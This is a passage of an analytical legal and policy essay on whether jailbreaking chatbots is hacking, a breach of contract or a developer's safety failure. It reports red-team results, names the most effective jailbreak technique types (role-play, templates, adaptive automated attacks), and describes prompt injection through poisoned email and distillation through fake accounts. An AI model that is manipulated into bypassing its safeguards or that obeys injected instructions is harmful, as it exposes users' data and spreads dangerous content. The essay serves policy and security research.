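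A jailbroken answer may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two jailbreaks that split up a request and disguise the reply. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 32.3% and 49% with the two jailbreaks. The CFAA does not require stolen information to be accurate, so errors would not excuse anyone. They do complicate the penalty, which can depend on what the information is worth. Kilovaty says he does not know how a court should value the output of a jailbreak.

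### The comparison with SQL injection

David C goes further and calls the comparison dangerous in a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. The post is written for engineers and does not discuss criminal law. It also uses "prompt injection" in the narrow sense, for applications that combine a developer's instructions with someone else's text, so it does not cover the jailbreaks Kilovaty has in mind.

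SQL injection puts a command where a program is supposed to receive data. A chatbot's text box is meant for instructions, so a jailbreaker sends the kind of input the system is designed to accept, and the provider objects to what the jailbreaker requests. An instruction hidden in an email is much closer to SQL injection, because the recipient wanted the assistant to read the email and the outsider made the assistant obey it.

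David C's main point, however, is about repair. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after which years of data leaks led programmers to adopt better methods, and it is now rare on websites. Prompt injection may never have an equivalent cure, and David C worries that developers who think the two are alike will wait for one. An attacker is no less responsible because a vulnerability can't be fixed. The ruling against Morris did not depend on how easily anyone could have fixed the mail program that his worm exploited.

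What the form connects to matters more, and in Kerr's example it was a private database. David C advises designers to assume that someone who deceives a model can do whatever they could do with direct access to its tools. If a shop connects its assistant to customer records and a user talks it into reading out a stranger's address, the result is the same as in SQL injection, and the same argument for calling it a crime applies. A chatbot with no tools or private data gives users no comparable access. The precedent therefore supports Kilovaty's argument least for the bomb recipes and hotwiring instructions he begins with.

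### How hard safeguards are to get past

Kilovaty himself raises the objection that a safeguard might be what Kerr calls a speed bump rather than a real barrier. He asks how good the code has to be to count as a barrier, and concedes that generative AI makes the distinction hard to apply. There are now fairly detailed measurements of how well safeguards work.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI systems. The researchers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They put each request to every model in plain words, then put it again after rewriting it with known jailbreak techniques. Each attempt was a single message with no follow-up. An automated judge decided whether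 the answer broke a published safety standard, and the researchers calculated a "resilience gap":

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that do not break the standard. A gap of ten percentage points means that the jailbreaks made another 10% of all answers unsafe.

On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models did much worse, with a gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, and the researchers do not know whether those models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests or confused the judge. The effect of jailbreaking was clearest for requests about violent crime, which the models answered unsafely 1.56% of the time in plain form and 16.67% after rewriting.

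These percentages are rough. Checked against human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have reported far more than 18.65% of answers as unsafe, but it shows how hard such answers are to score. The benchmark also left out closed commercial models, partly because their terms of service may prohibit this kind of testing, so it provides little evidence about the filters around a product like ChatGPT or Claude.

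Cunningham and colleagues tested those filters by paying people to attack them. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found four for Anthropic's earlier filters, after an average of 27 hours' work each, and one for a filter that read questions and answers together, after 100 hours. No paid tester found one for a two-stage version that used less computing power, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The researchers still wrote that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

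The attackers improved too. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The team Davies leads at the UK AI Security Institute, which attacks models to test them, had still broken every system it tried by December 2025. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method that refines an attack using only a model's outward responses, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Two months later the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges were also broken within hours,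 and the institute extended that jailbreak to longer tasks by agents within days.

Newer models resist jailbreaks better than older ones but are still not secure. In Anthropic's automated tests, an attacker had 400 turns and could go back whenever the model blocked a request. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of tests against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies used different tests, so the percentages do not show which company's model is safer. An outside study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and both models resisted most of them. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

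A casual user who tries one trick on a leading model will therefore usually fail, but a skilled team with a day to spare will often succeed. The difficulty also depends on the subject. Davies found that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. If a safeguard has to be strong to count as a barrier, the same chatbot has a barrier around some topics but not others, and which topics those are could change with the next update.

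### A gate that opens on some tries

Kerr's test, however, is about checking identity, not strength, so a filter that treats every customer alike would remain a speed bump even if it took a thousand hours to beat. Kilovaty borrows the distinction but asks instead how good the code is. Providers are moving some safeguards closer to Kerr's test. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and Anthropic expects to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) on Fable 5 until it can limit such work to "known good actors".

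Kilovaty argues well that a safeguard can fail sometimes and still be a gate, just as a weak lock is still a lock. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but a thief who guesses the right one has still broken into the account. The testers who attacked Anthropic's earlier filters found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, or about one in every 53,000. The comparison is loose because their queries were not random guesses, but it is hard to see why occasional failures should stop the filter from counting as a barrier when the PIN counts as one. The Justice Department also holds that a conventional barrier need not be strong to support a charge.

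The comparison fails because a bank knows which four digits open an account and who may use them, while an AI company has no list of the prompts that should work. Instead, the company trains a filter on examples to estimate how closely a new request resembles the dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as well, and calls this allowance a "safety margin". Someone who rewords a blocked request may therefore be defeating the filter or correcting its mistake.

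The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a jailbreak from permitted use. Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris's fuller account of the code that the model refused to review and then agreed to repair. Some of it was open-source code with publicly known flaws, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. They did several steps by hand to turn the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's guide to the filters, published after it restored the model, lists fixing already identified flaws as a benign use. At least for the code with known flaws, the company wanted the model to grant the request for a repair. Yet the US government treated the episode as a jailbreak. Under Kilovaty's theory, the same sequence of prompts could be a crime or routine maintenance, depending on whose description of the safeguards a court accepted.

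Randomness causes a further problem, because two people can send a model identical words and one may get a refusal while the other gets an answer. The second person has seen no sign of a safeguard. If both have entered a forbidden area, the crime cannot be overcoming an obstacle, because only one of them met any. A court could avoid this problem by asking what each person knew. Someone who pushes at a door marked "private" until a faulty latch gives way is trespassing because of the sign, however little force it took. On that approach, a refusal matters as a warning, and the hours a user spends getting past it are evidence that they understood the warning.

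### What a prompt shows about intent

The meaningless suffix in Kilovaty's drunk-driving example makes intent look easier to prove than it usually would be. In the MLCommons tests, role-play and ready-made templates had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 35.7%, followed by requests placed inside a structured format, at 32.8%. The rates for encoded text, direct orders to override the rules and small distortions of wording were between 12.0% and 14.9%, so the techniques that look most like tampering were among the least effective. A role-play prompt from someone who wants a poison recipe may read much like one from a novelist, and a jury would need other evidence to tell them apart.

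How a person behaves over a whole session can show that they meant to get past a safeguard. The British institute's testers got one chatbot to give a recipe for a lethal mixture by sending it thousands of automated prompts after it had declined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Nobody who did that could claim to have misunderstood the refusal. But such persistence doesn't show why someone wanted to get past the safeguard. It is normal in security testing, and the institute reports what it finds to the companies so that they can fix it.

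The statute also requires the user to intend access that they lack permission for, and Kilovaty infers that intent rather quickly from the fact that the prompt was deliberate. A person can design an input with great care while believing that a chatbot open to the public has no closed areas, and many lawyers would share that belief.

### Keeping the crime small

Kilovaty would aim the criminal law at the worst cases, such as malicious code, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material, rather than at everyone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards. He accepts that some manipulation is protected speech or security research, and the article proposes ways to separate serious acts from minor ones. He also says that prosecution is no substitute for better security at the AI companies.

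The CFAA contains no such limit. If a safeguard counts as a gate, a user who gets a children's storytelling app to swear has passed through one too. Harmless cases like this would go unprosecuted only if prosecutors chose to leave them alone. The Supreme Court found a similar position unacceptable in *Van Buren*.

Kilovaty suggests that the law may eventually have to change. The line between a misdemeanour and a felony could depend on whether the information is dangerous rather than how much it is worth. He also raises the possibility of basing authorization more on the user's state of mind and the content they generate.

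Danger is hard to grade consistently, even for professionals. The MLCommons standard includes a score for whether an answer gives practical help with a harmful act, rather than background or common knowledge. Kilovaty's reform would need to draw roughly the same line. When nine reviewers scored the same 40 answers, their reliability was 0.88 on whether an answer broke the standard overall, but only 0.63 on practical help.

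Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks measures danger against what attackers can already do with other tools, so the same output can be graded differently over time. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rank as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale may be a sensible way for a company to decide what to fix first, but if it were part of a criminal offence, guilt or punishment would depend on facts about other people's software that the defendant might not know.

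Judging the act by its content also weakens the case for applying hacking law. Kilovaty writes that in the worst cases the nature of the content matters more than whether the code was a good enough barrier. Someone who wants malicious code can download an open-weight model, and Davies found such models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. If they run it on their own computer, the output may be just as dangerous, but they have not accessed anyone else's machine, so the CFAA does not apply.

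## The view that it is a breach of contract at most

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has an account, types into the box the company provides and reads the reply. They don't guess a password or open anyone else's files. They get the model to answer a request the company wanted it to refuse. On the contract view, the user has broken only their agreement to the company's terms, which is a private matter between the two, as it would be if a gym member filmed a workout after agreeing not to.

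### What users agree to

OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its *Services Agreement* forbids business customers to do the same. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures". Its usage policy is narrower, because it covers only people who bypass guardrails on purpose and "without prior authorization". Someone who stumbles on a jailbreak does not break that rule. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents. Google bans circumventing its safety filters. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of these three companies, DeepSeek and xAI, and found that they varied substantially in strictness.

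A contract binds only people who have agreed to it, but American courts do not require much to find agreement. Most will enforce a website's terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them, for instance through a conspicuous link on its front page, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). Peter Henderson teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. When they wrote, new Claude users had to accept its terms before opening an account, which is the safer method for a company that wants to enforce its terms. ChatGPT's home page linked to its terms, and people could use a version of it without logging in.

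In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had breached Facebook's and Instagram's terms, because Bright Data could collect public pages without logging in to an account subject to those terms. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot without logging in could try the same defence, although OpenAI's terms treat any use of its services as agreement to them.

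Other people, such as the sender of the poisoned email, are not party to the contract. Anthropic states that its usage policy covers the end users of products built on Claude, but a shopper who chats with a supermarket's assistant may never have seen or accepted it. The contract view is therefore most plausible for the coaxed chatbot and the false professional. It would imply that the sender of the poisoned email had done nothing wrong.

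### Suspension, injunctions and damages

The quickest remedy is to end the user's access. Anthropic can close an account without notice if it believes the user broke the terms, and it then owes no refund for the rest of the subscription. OpenAI can also suspend or delete an account for a breach. Users of either service can appeal to the company.

A company can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, and a person who disobeys it can be punished for contempt. Anthropic tries to make injunctions easy to get through its consumer terms, in which users agree in advance that breaking the rules on use would cause "irreparable harm" and give up any demand that the company prove actual damage. A judge does not have to accept that concession. OpenAI sends most disputes to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, but it keeps the right to ask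 a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

Damages are harder to get, because they normally compensate for a loss and a provider loses very little when a user gets a chatbot to swear. A subscriber has already paid for the cost of computing the answer. Under Anthropic's terms, the user also agrees that the damages "would be difficult to determine", which helps the company argue for an injunction but weakens a claim for damages. The loss could be much larger if a jailbreak led to a lawsuit against the provider. Anthropic's terms require users to cover losses and legal fees that arise from their breach, whereas OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses and organisations.

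### Why Henderson and Lemley would not call it hacking

Henderson and Lemley read *Van Buren* as ending CFAA claims that rest only on a breach of a public website's terms. They doubt that getting around a model's trained refusal changes this. If someone uses a model's output to break into another company's site, the break-in may violate the CFAA, but the use of the model does not. If the complaint is only that someone got the model to produce text its maker wanted to block, "it seems a stretch to call that hacking". The user has asked a question in a form that the model will answer, for example by presenting a forbidden request as material for a security class, and has not bypassed a restriction in code or faked a password.

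Henderson and Lemley also examine two other laws that a provider might try. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2024 researchers and the Justice Department asked the US Copyright Office to exempt AI research from that rule. The Office saw no need for an exemption because, in its view, bypassing a model's guardrails is not circumvention under the Act. The other law is trespass to chattels, a civil wrong that covers interference with someone's belongings. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that a company suing over unwanted emails had to show injury to its computers, and that distraction caused by the emails' content was not enough. A provider that objects to what its model wrote has much the same problem, because its servers ran normally.

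Part of this case is out of date. Henderson and Lemley describe guardrails as "extremely brittle" and note that putting a request in the past tense could defeat them. Anthropic's recent filters, which are restrictions in code, are far harder to defeat. One of Henderson and Lemley's examples also fits chatbots poorly. They imagine someone who downloads an image generator and removes its filter, and they call this misuse of something the person lawfully holds. A user of Claude or ChatGPT doesn't hold the model, and the filter blocks text they have not yet received.

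Their main point does not depend on how strong the filter is. The company invited the customer to use the model, and a stronger filter only makes the company's wishes clearer. It does not turn the blocked answers into a separate part of the computer, as Kilovaty's theory requires.

### Whether the terms would hold up

Henderson and Lemley call AI companies' terms a "mirage" because they doubt that the companies could enforce many of them. Their first reason is that the companies lack a property right. Ordinary software companies can rely on copyright. If a customer breaks a condition of the licence, copying the program may become infringement, and the company can sue any infringer, including people who never agreed to the licence.

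AI companies probably have no copyright to rely on. The Copyright Office requires a human author, so a company cannot claim copyright in the text its model generates. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning probably applies to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, because an automated training process sets them. The companies also give away any rights they might have in the output. OpenAI assigns them to the user, but Anthropic does so only if the user complies with its terms, so a jailbreaker may not receive whatever rights Anthropic might have.

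That leaves contract law, which in the United States is mostly state law. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a rule called preemption. Courts usually ask whether the claim contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. They disagree about whether a contract supplies one:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. On this reasoning, the agreement is itself the extra element, and preemption almost never defeats a contract claim.
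- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit went the other way. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. It did not own the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of service, and the court held that the Copyright Act displaced the claim.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued over the copying of public posts that belonged to its users. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco asked whether the contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He ruled against X, which in his view was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system".

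Henderson and Lemley conclude that terms forbidding people to train competing models on a company's output are the most likely to fail. Such terms control copying, and because they also suppress competition, courts may refuse to enforce them on public policy grounds. Courts are more likely to enforce terms against harmful uses. A ban on impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and reputation, which copyright does not cover.

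The article does not analyse a ban on bypassing safeguards in the same way, but such a ban looks safer from preemption than either of the terms it does analyse, because it limits what a person does to the service while using it and has little to do with what they copy afterwards. Preemption, which takes up much of the article, is therefore a weak reason to think a provider would lose a contract case against a jailbreaker, and the difficulty of proving a loss is a better one.

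This remains a prediction until someone sues. In December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, even though people were openly using image models to make sexual pictures of others without consent. They suspect that companies are reluctant partly because a ruling enforcing terms of use could be used against them, since they train on material copied from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. OpenAI did invoke its terms in court in February 2024, but in its own defence, arguing that The New York Times had used "deceptive prompts" to obtain copies of the newspaper's articles.

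Courts sometimes enforce website terms, as LinkedIn's contract victory over hiQ showed. But hiQ had built a business on the profiles it copied, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who spends an evening jailbreaking a chatbot.

### Bans without a court

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can close an account without going to court, and Henderson and Lemley accept that this makes its terms enforceable in practice. They mention that OpenAI banned a developer in January 2024 for building a bot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Later that year, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

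Companies now ban accounts on a very large scale. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. In the first half of 2026, it received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

These figures show that bans are routine, but not how many of them concern jailbreaks. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, and it also bans people for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. There were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Many of the banned accounts may have been fakes that nobody wanted to defend, but real users may also have given up or opened another account. Roughly one ban was reversed for every ten appeals, which suggests that mistakes are fairly common among contested bans. In a lawsuit,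 Anthropic would have had to prove the breach before getting a remedy.

An express ban also weakens the legal position of anyone who returns under another name, as Facebook's letter weakened that of Power Ventures. The return, rather than the jailbreak, may then be more than a breach of contract.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The contract view is hardest to defend when the user is a rival company. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies do it with their own models to make cheaper versions, and their terms forbid outsiders from doing it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

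| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread traffic over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

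Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, so the account comes from one side.

Very little of this resembles a jailbreak. Anthropic's sample prompt asks for careful data analysis, and Anthropic concedes that such a request may seem harmless on its own. The sign of misuse was that the same kind of request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Across all three campaigns, the average was only about 670 exchanges per account. This is policy evasion, because the false accounts got around the company's checks on who its customers were, while the model mostly responded as it would to anyone.

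Even so, Anthropic calls the campaigns "attacks" and, in the same document, a violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The press was split between the two descriptions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported a breach of terms. The security press called the campaigns attacks, as in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Fortune (2026) wrote that the companies were accused of violating "corporate law", though the statement it quoted mentions only the terms and the regional restrictions.

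Anthropic listed better detection, stricter checks on the kinds of account that copiers exploit most, changes to make Claude's answers less useful for training, and the sharing of evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It did not list a lawsuit. Contract law would have served it poorly, because the rule against distillation is the kind that Henderson and Lemley expect courts to strike down, and the loss from a competitor's improvement is hard to price. The resellers may also have been the only ones to accept Anthropic's terms, so the companies that bought answers from them may not have promised Anthropic anything.

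In November 2026, OpenAI added a section on training to its usage policies that addresses some of these weaknesses. It applies to people who do the work for or through somebody else, even if they never train the resulting model. That covers the reseller more securely, but it still cannot bind a buyer who has agreed to nothing. The section also gives a safety reason for the ban, which is that training on a model's outputs can pass on its abilities without its safeguards. If a court accepted that reason, the rule would look more like a ban on harmful use and might survive preemption. Henderson and Lemley anticipated this argument, and would deny protection to safety terms that disguise commercial restrictions. OpenAI's terms for individuals still include an openly commercial restriction, which forbids using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

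Anthropic has a better argument about the false accounts than about the copying. Claude was closed to customers in China, and the networks kept opening accounts after Anthropic had shut others down, which resembles Power Ventures evading Facebook's block. But Facebook had also written to Power Ventures directly, whereas banning a reseller's account notifies only the reseller. To use the CFAA against the companies behind the traffic, Anthropic would have to show that those companies knew they had been refused access.

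## The view that it is neither, but a safety failure for the developer to fix

Kilovaty analyzes jailbreaking as a possible crime, and Henderson and Lemley analyze it as a possible breach of contract. It can also be seen as a product defect. A user who coaxes a public chatbot into writing something forbidden hasn't entered a system that was closed to them or taken anyone else's data, and the servers still run as they should. The model has produced text that its developer tried to train it not to produce, and only the developer can fix that. Suing or prosecuting the user doesn't make the model less likely to give the next person the same answer.

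The best evidence for this view is that models also fail when nobody is attacking them. In the MLCommons tests, the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests was more than half the rate for requests rewritten as jailbreaks, so most of the problem existed without jailbreaks. Nobody would call the plain requests hacking, and a developer must do much the same work to reduce unsafe answers in both cases.

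That shows the developer has something to fix, but people can still exploit a defect on purpose. If a shop's till springs open when thumped, a person who thumps it and takes the money is still a thief. Someone who holds the safety view would answer that the user takes only text that the model wrote for them, and the developer has lost nothing.

Better safeguards reduce the problem. The first generation of Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. Lawsuits against users seem very unlikely to have that effect.

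### How companies separate safety from security

Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) sorts the harms the team finds into security and safety. Security covers harms such as stolen or altered data and stolen credentials, while safety covers illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech and child abuse material.

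Microsoft makes the same division when it rates reports from outsiders. A prompt injection is "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. It is "Important" if the user has to click on something first. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate, considering how detailed the answer was and whether the information was available elsewhere. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons qualifies only if it includes information that the public cannot readily find. The poisoned email could therefore get the top rating while the coaxed chatbot gets none, even if the same wording worked on both models.

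OpenAI gave a practical reason for the division in 2023, when it started paying outsiders for reports of flaws. On the programme's page, quoted by TechTarget, it described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Fixing them often takes substantial research. OpenAI paid nothing for reports about the content of answers unless the issue also had a security impact it could verify directly, but reports of exposed account keys were eligible.

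The companies accept only part of the safety view. They agree that an ordinary jailbreak is not a security vulnerability, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still forbid users to attempt one. Google's usage policy classes jailbreaking as a security matter, although Google's security rewards exclude it. The policy covers what users may lose their accounts for, while the reward rules cover what Google will pay researchers for. A company's refusal to pay for a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the user did nothing wrong.

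### What earns a reward

A vulnerability reward programme, or bug bounty, is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Its rules show fairly precisely which flaws a company treats as security vulnerabilities, because they determine which reports it pays for.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the company's consumer chatbot and requires a demonstrated security impact. It excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker. It also excludes harmful content, which researchers can report through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm". Attempts to extract the system prompt earn no bounty, and Microsoft does not consider extraction a vulnerability, though a business that treats its system prompt as a trade secret would presumably disagree.

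Google opened an AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended) are outside its scope. Google asks people to report these through tools in its products, which also collect details of the model and the context. Yet the programme pays for attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive information or copy a model's parameters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that interaction with a generative model must be an integral part of the flaw. A researcher who hides an instruction in an email could therefore earn a reward for what it makes the assistant do, but not for the prompt injection itself. SecurityWeek later reported that Google paid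 researchers more than $890,000 through the programme in 2025.

Anthropic limits its public programme to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address for model safety. The policy sets no scale of rewards, but Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk.

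OpenAI has two public programmes. The older one pays for reports of security flaws, and OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The newer one, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March, pays for reports of safety and abuse risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's information. It also covers the exposure of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways of evading account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI gives the examples of getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would easily find. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can move one to the other team. The safety programme paid up to $7,500 when it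 opened, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

| Company | Finding | Top reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | exceptional critical security flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Pogorelec |
| OpenAI | other critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 before bonuses | Pogorelec |
| OpenAI | safety flaw, such as a hijacked agent | $7,500 | Quinn |
| Microsoft | code injection in Copilot | $30,000 | Microsoft |
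| Microsoft | SQL injection in Copilot | $20,000 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft | manipulation of Copilot's responses, with a security impact | $8,000 | Microsoft |
| Google | attack that changes a victim's account or data | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Google | leak of sensitive data from a main product | $15,000 | SecurityWeek |

The companies disagree most about the poisoned email. Microsoft rates it as a security flaw, possibly of the highest severity, and Google pays for its effects as it would for other attacks on a user's account. OpenAI lists it under safety, where the top reward is a quarter of the maximum for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT. The victim's files are equally exposed in each case. Microsoft also pays less than half as much for manipulating Copilot's responses as for attacking its database. But when a report fits several categories,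 Microsoft pays the highest award available, so an injection that exposes private data might earn up to $12,000 as information disclosure.

### Rewards for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for jailbreaks in separate campaigns, usually by invitation. They mainly want universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for one that worked against filters it had not yet released. In February 2025 it tested a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a challenge. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, describes the challenge in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

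Anthropic raised its offer to $25,000 that May, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). It asked participants to attack updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and find methods that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The campaign ended that month, and participants moved to another invitation-only programme, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums.

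OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set a similar task. Participants had to find one prompt that, when entered in a new chat, would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The first person to manage it would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts would receive $10,000.

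The difference in price makes sense if the worry is a person with a long project, such as making a weapon, who would have many questions and get little help from a trick that works on only one of them. A universal jailbreak is also much closer to a conventional bug, because it is a single method that another person can repeat, and the company can test whether a new filter stops it. OpenAI's argument that safety issues are not discrete bugs is therefore weakest for universal jailbreaks, the kind that it and Anthropic most want to hear about. Anthropic's announcement defines a universal jailbreak as "a vulnerability", a word its public programme uses only for flaws in infrastructure and code.

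### An unanswered report

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published by a Greek technology news site on 5 December, carries a complaint from a researcher who studies the security of AI models. In July the researcher had described several ways round the protections in Anthropic's chatbots, together with collaborators from SEI CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the researcher, Anthropic does not answer emails from people who point out its mistakes, and a jailbreak still works.

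This is one side's account, and the lack of a reply doesn't mean the report was judged invalid. Anthropic's rules suggest how such a report could go unanswered without the company breaking a promise. The company promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and to evaluate them promptly. It also invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but it excludes jailbreaks from the programme and sets no deadline for a reply. The researcher argues that a known way past the safeguards stays open in the meantime, whatever the company calls it.

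The same policy contains a clearer refusal, about Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. In one mode, Claude Code can edit any file in its working folder without asking each time, and other software on the computer may run the changed files. Anthropic does not count this as a vulnerability, because the user chose to turn the mode on. That answer is reasonable when Claude makes a mistake, but less convincing when an outsider has planted instructions in a file that Claude reads, because the user did not agree to let a stranger edit the folder through Claude. Anthropic does accept reports about ways to bypass Claude Code's request for permission to run a command, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix.

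### What may go unrecorded

Calling something a safety issue can reduce the attention it gets. A security report normally gets a severity rating and someone to deal with it, and may end up in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whereas a jailbreak reported through a feedback button may leave no trace outside the company. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that flaws in AI often involve probabilistic systems and do not fit traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Excluding such flaws from reward programmes adds to the difficulty, because it gives researchers less reason to write a careful report.

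Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose safety programme does not accept jailbreaks, so a researcher who finds one may be unable to report it to either company. Other exclusions are more ordinary. Microsoft usually pays nothing for types of flaw that it is already trying to fix broadly, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* rule out rewards for issues the company already knows about. Companies have good reason not to pay twice for the same discovery, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company plans to fix an issue it already knows about.

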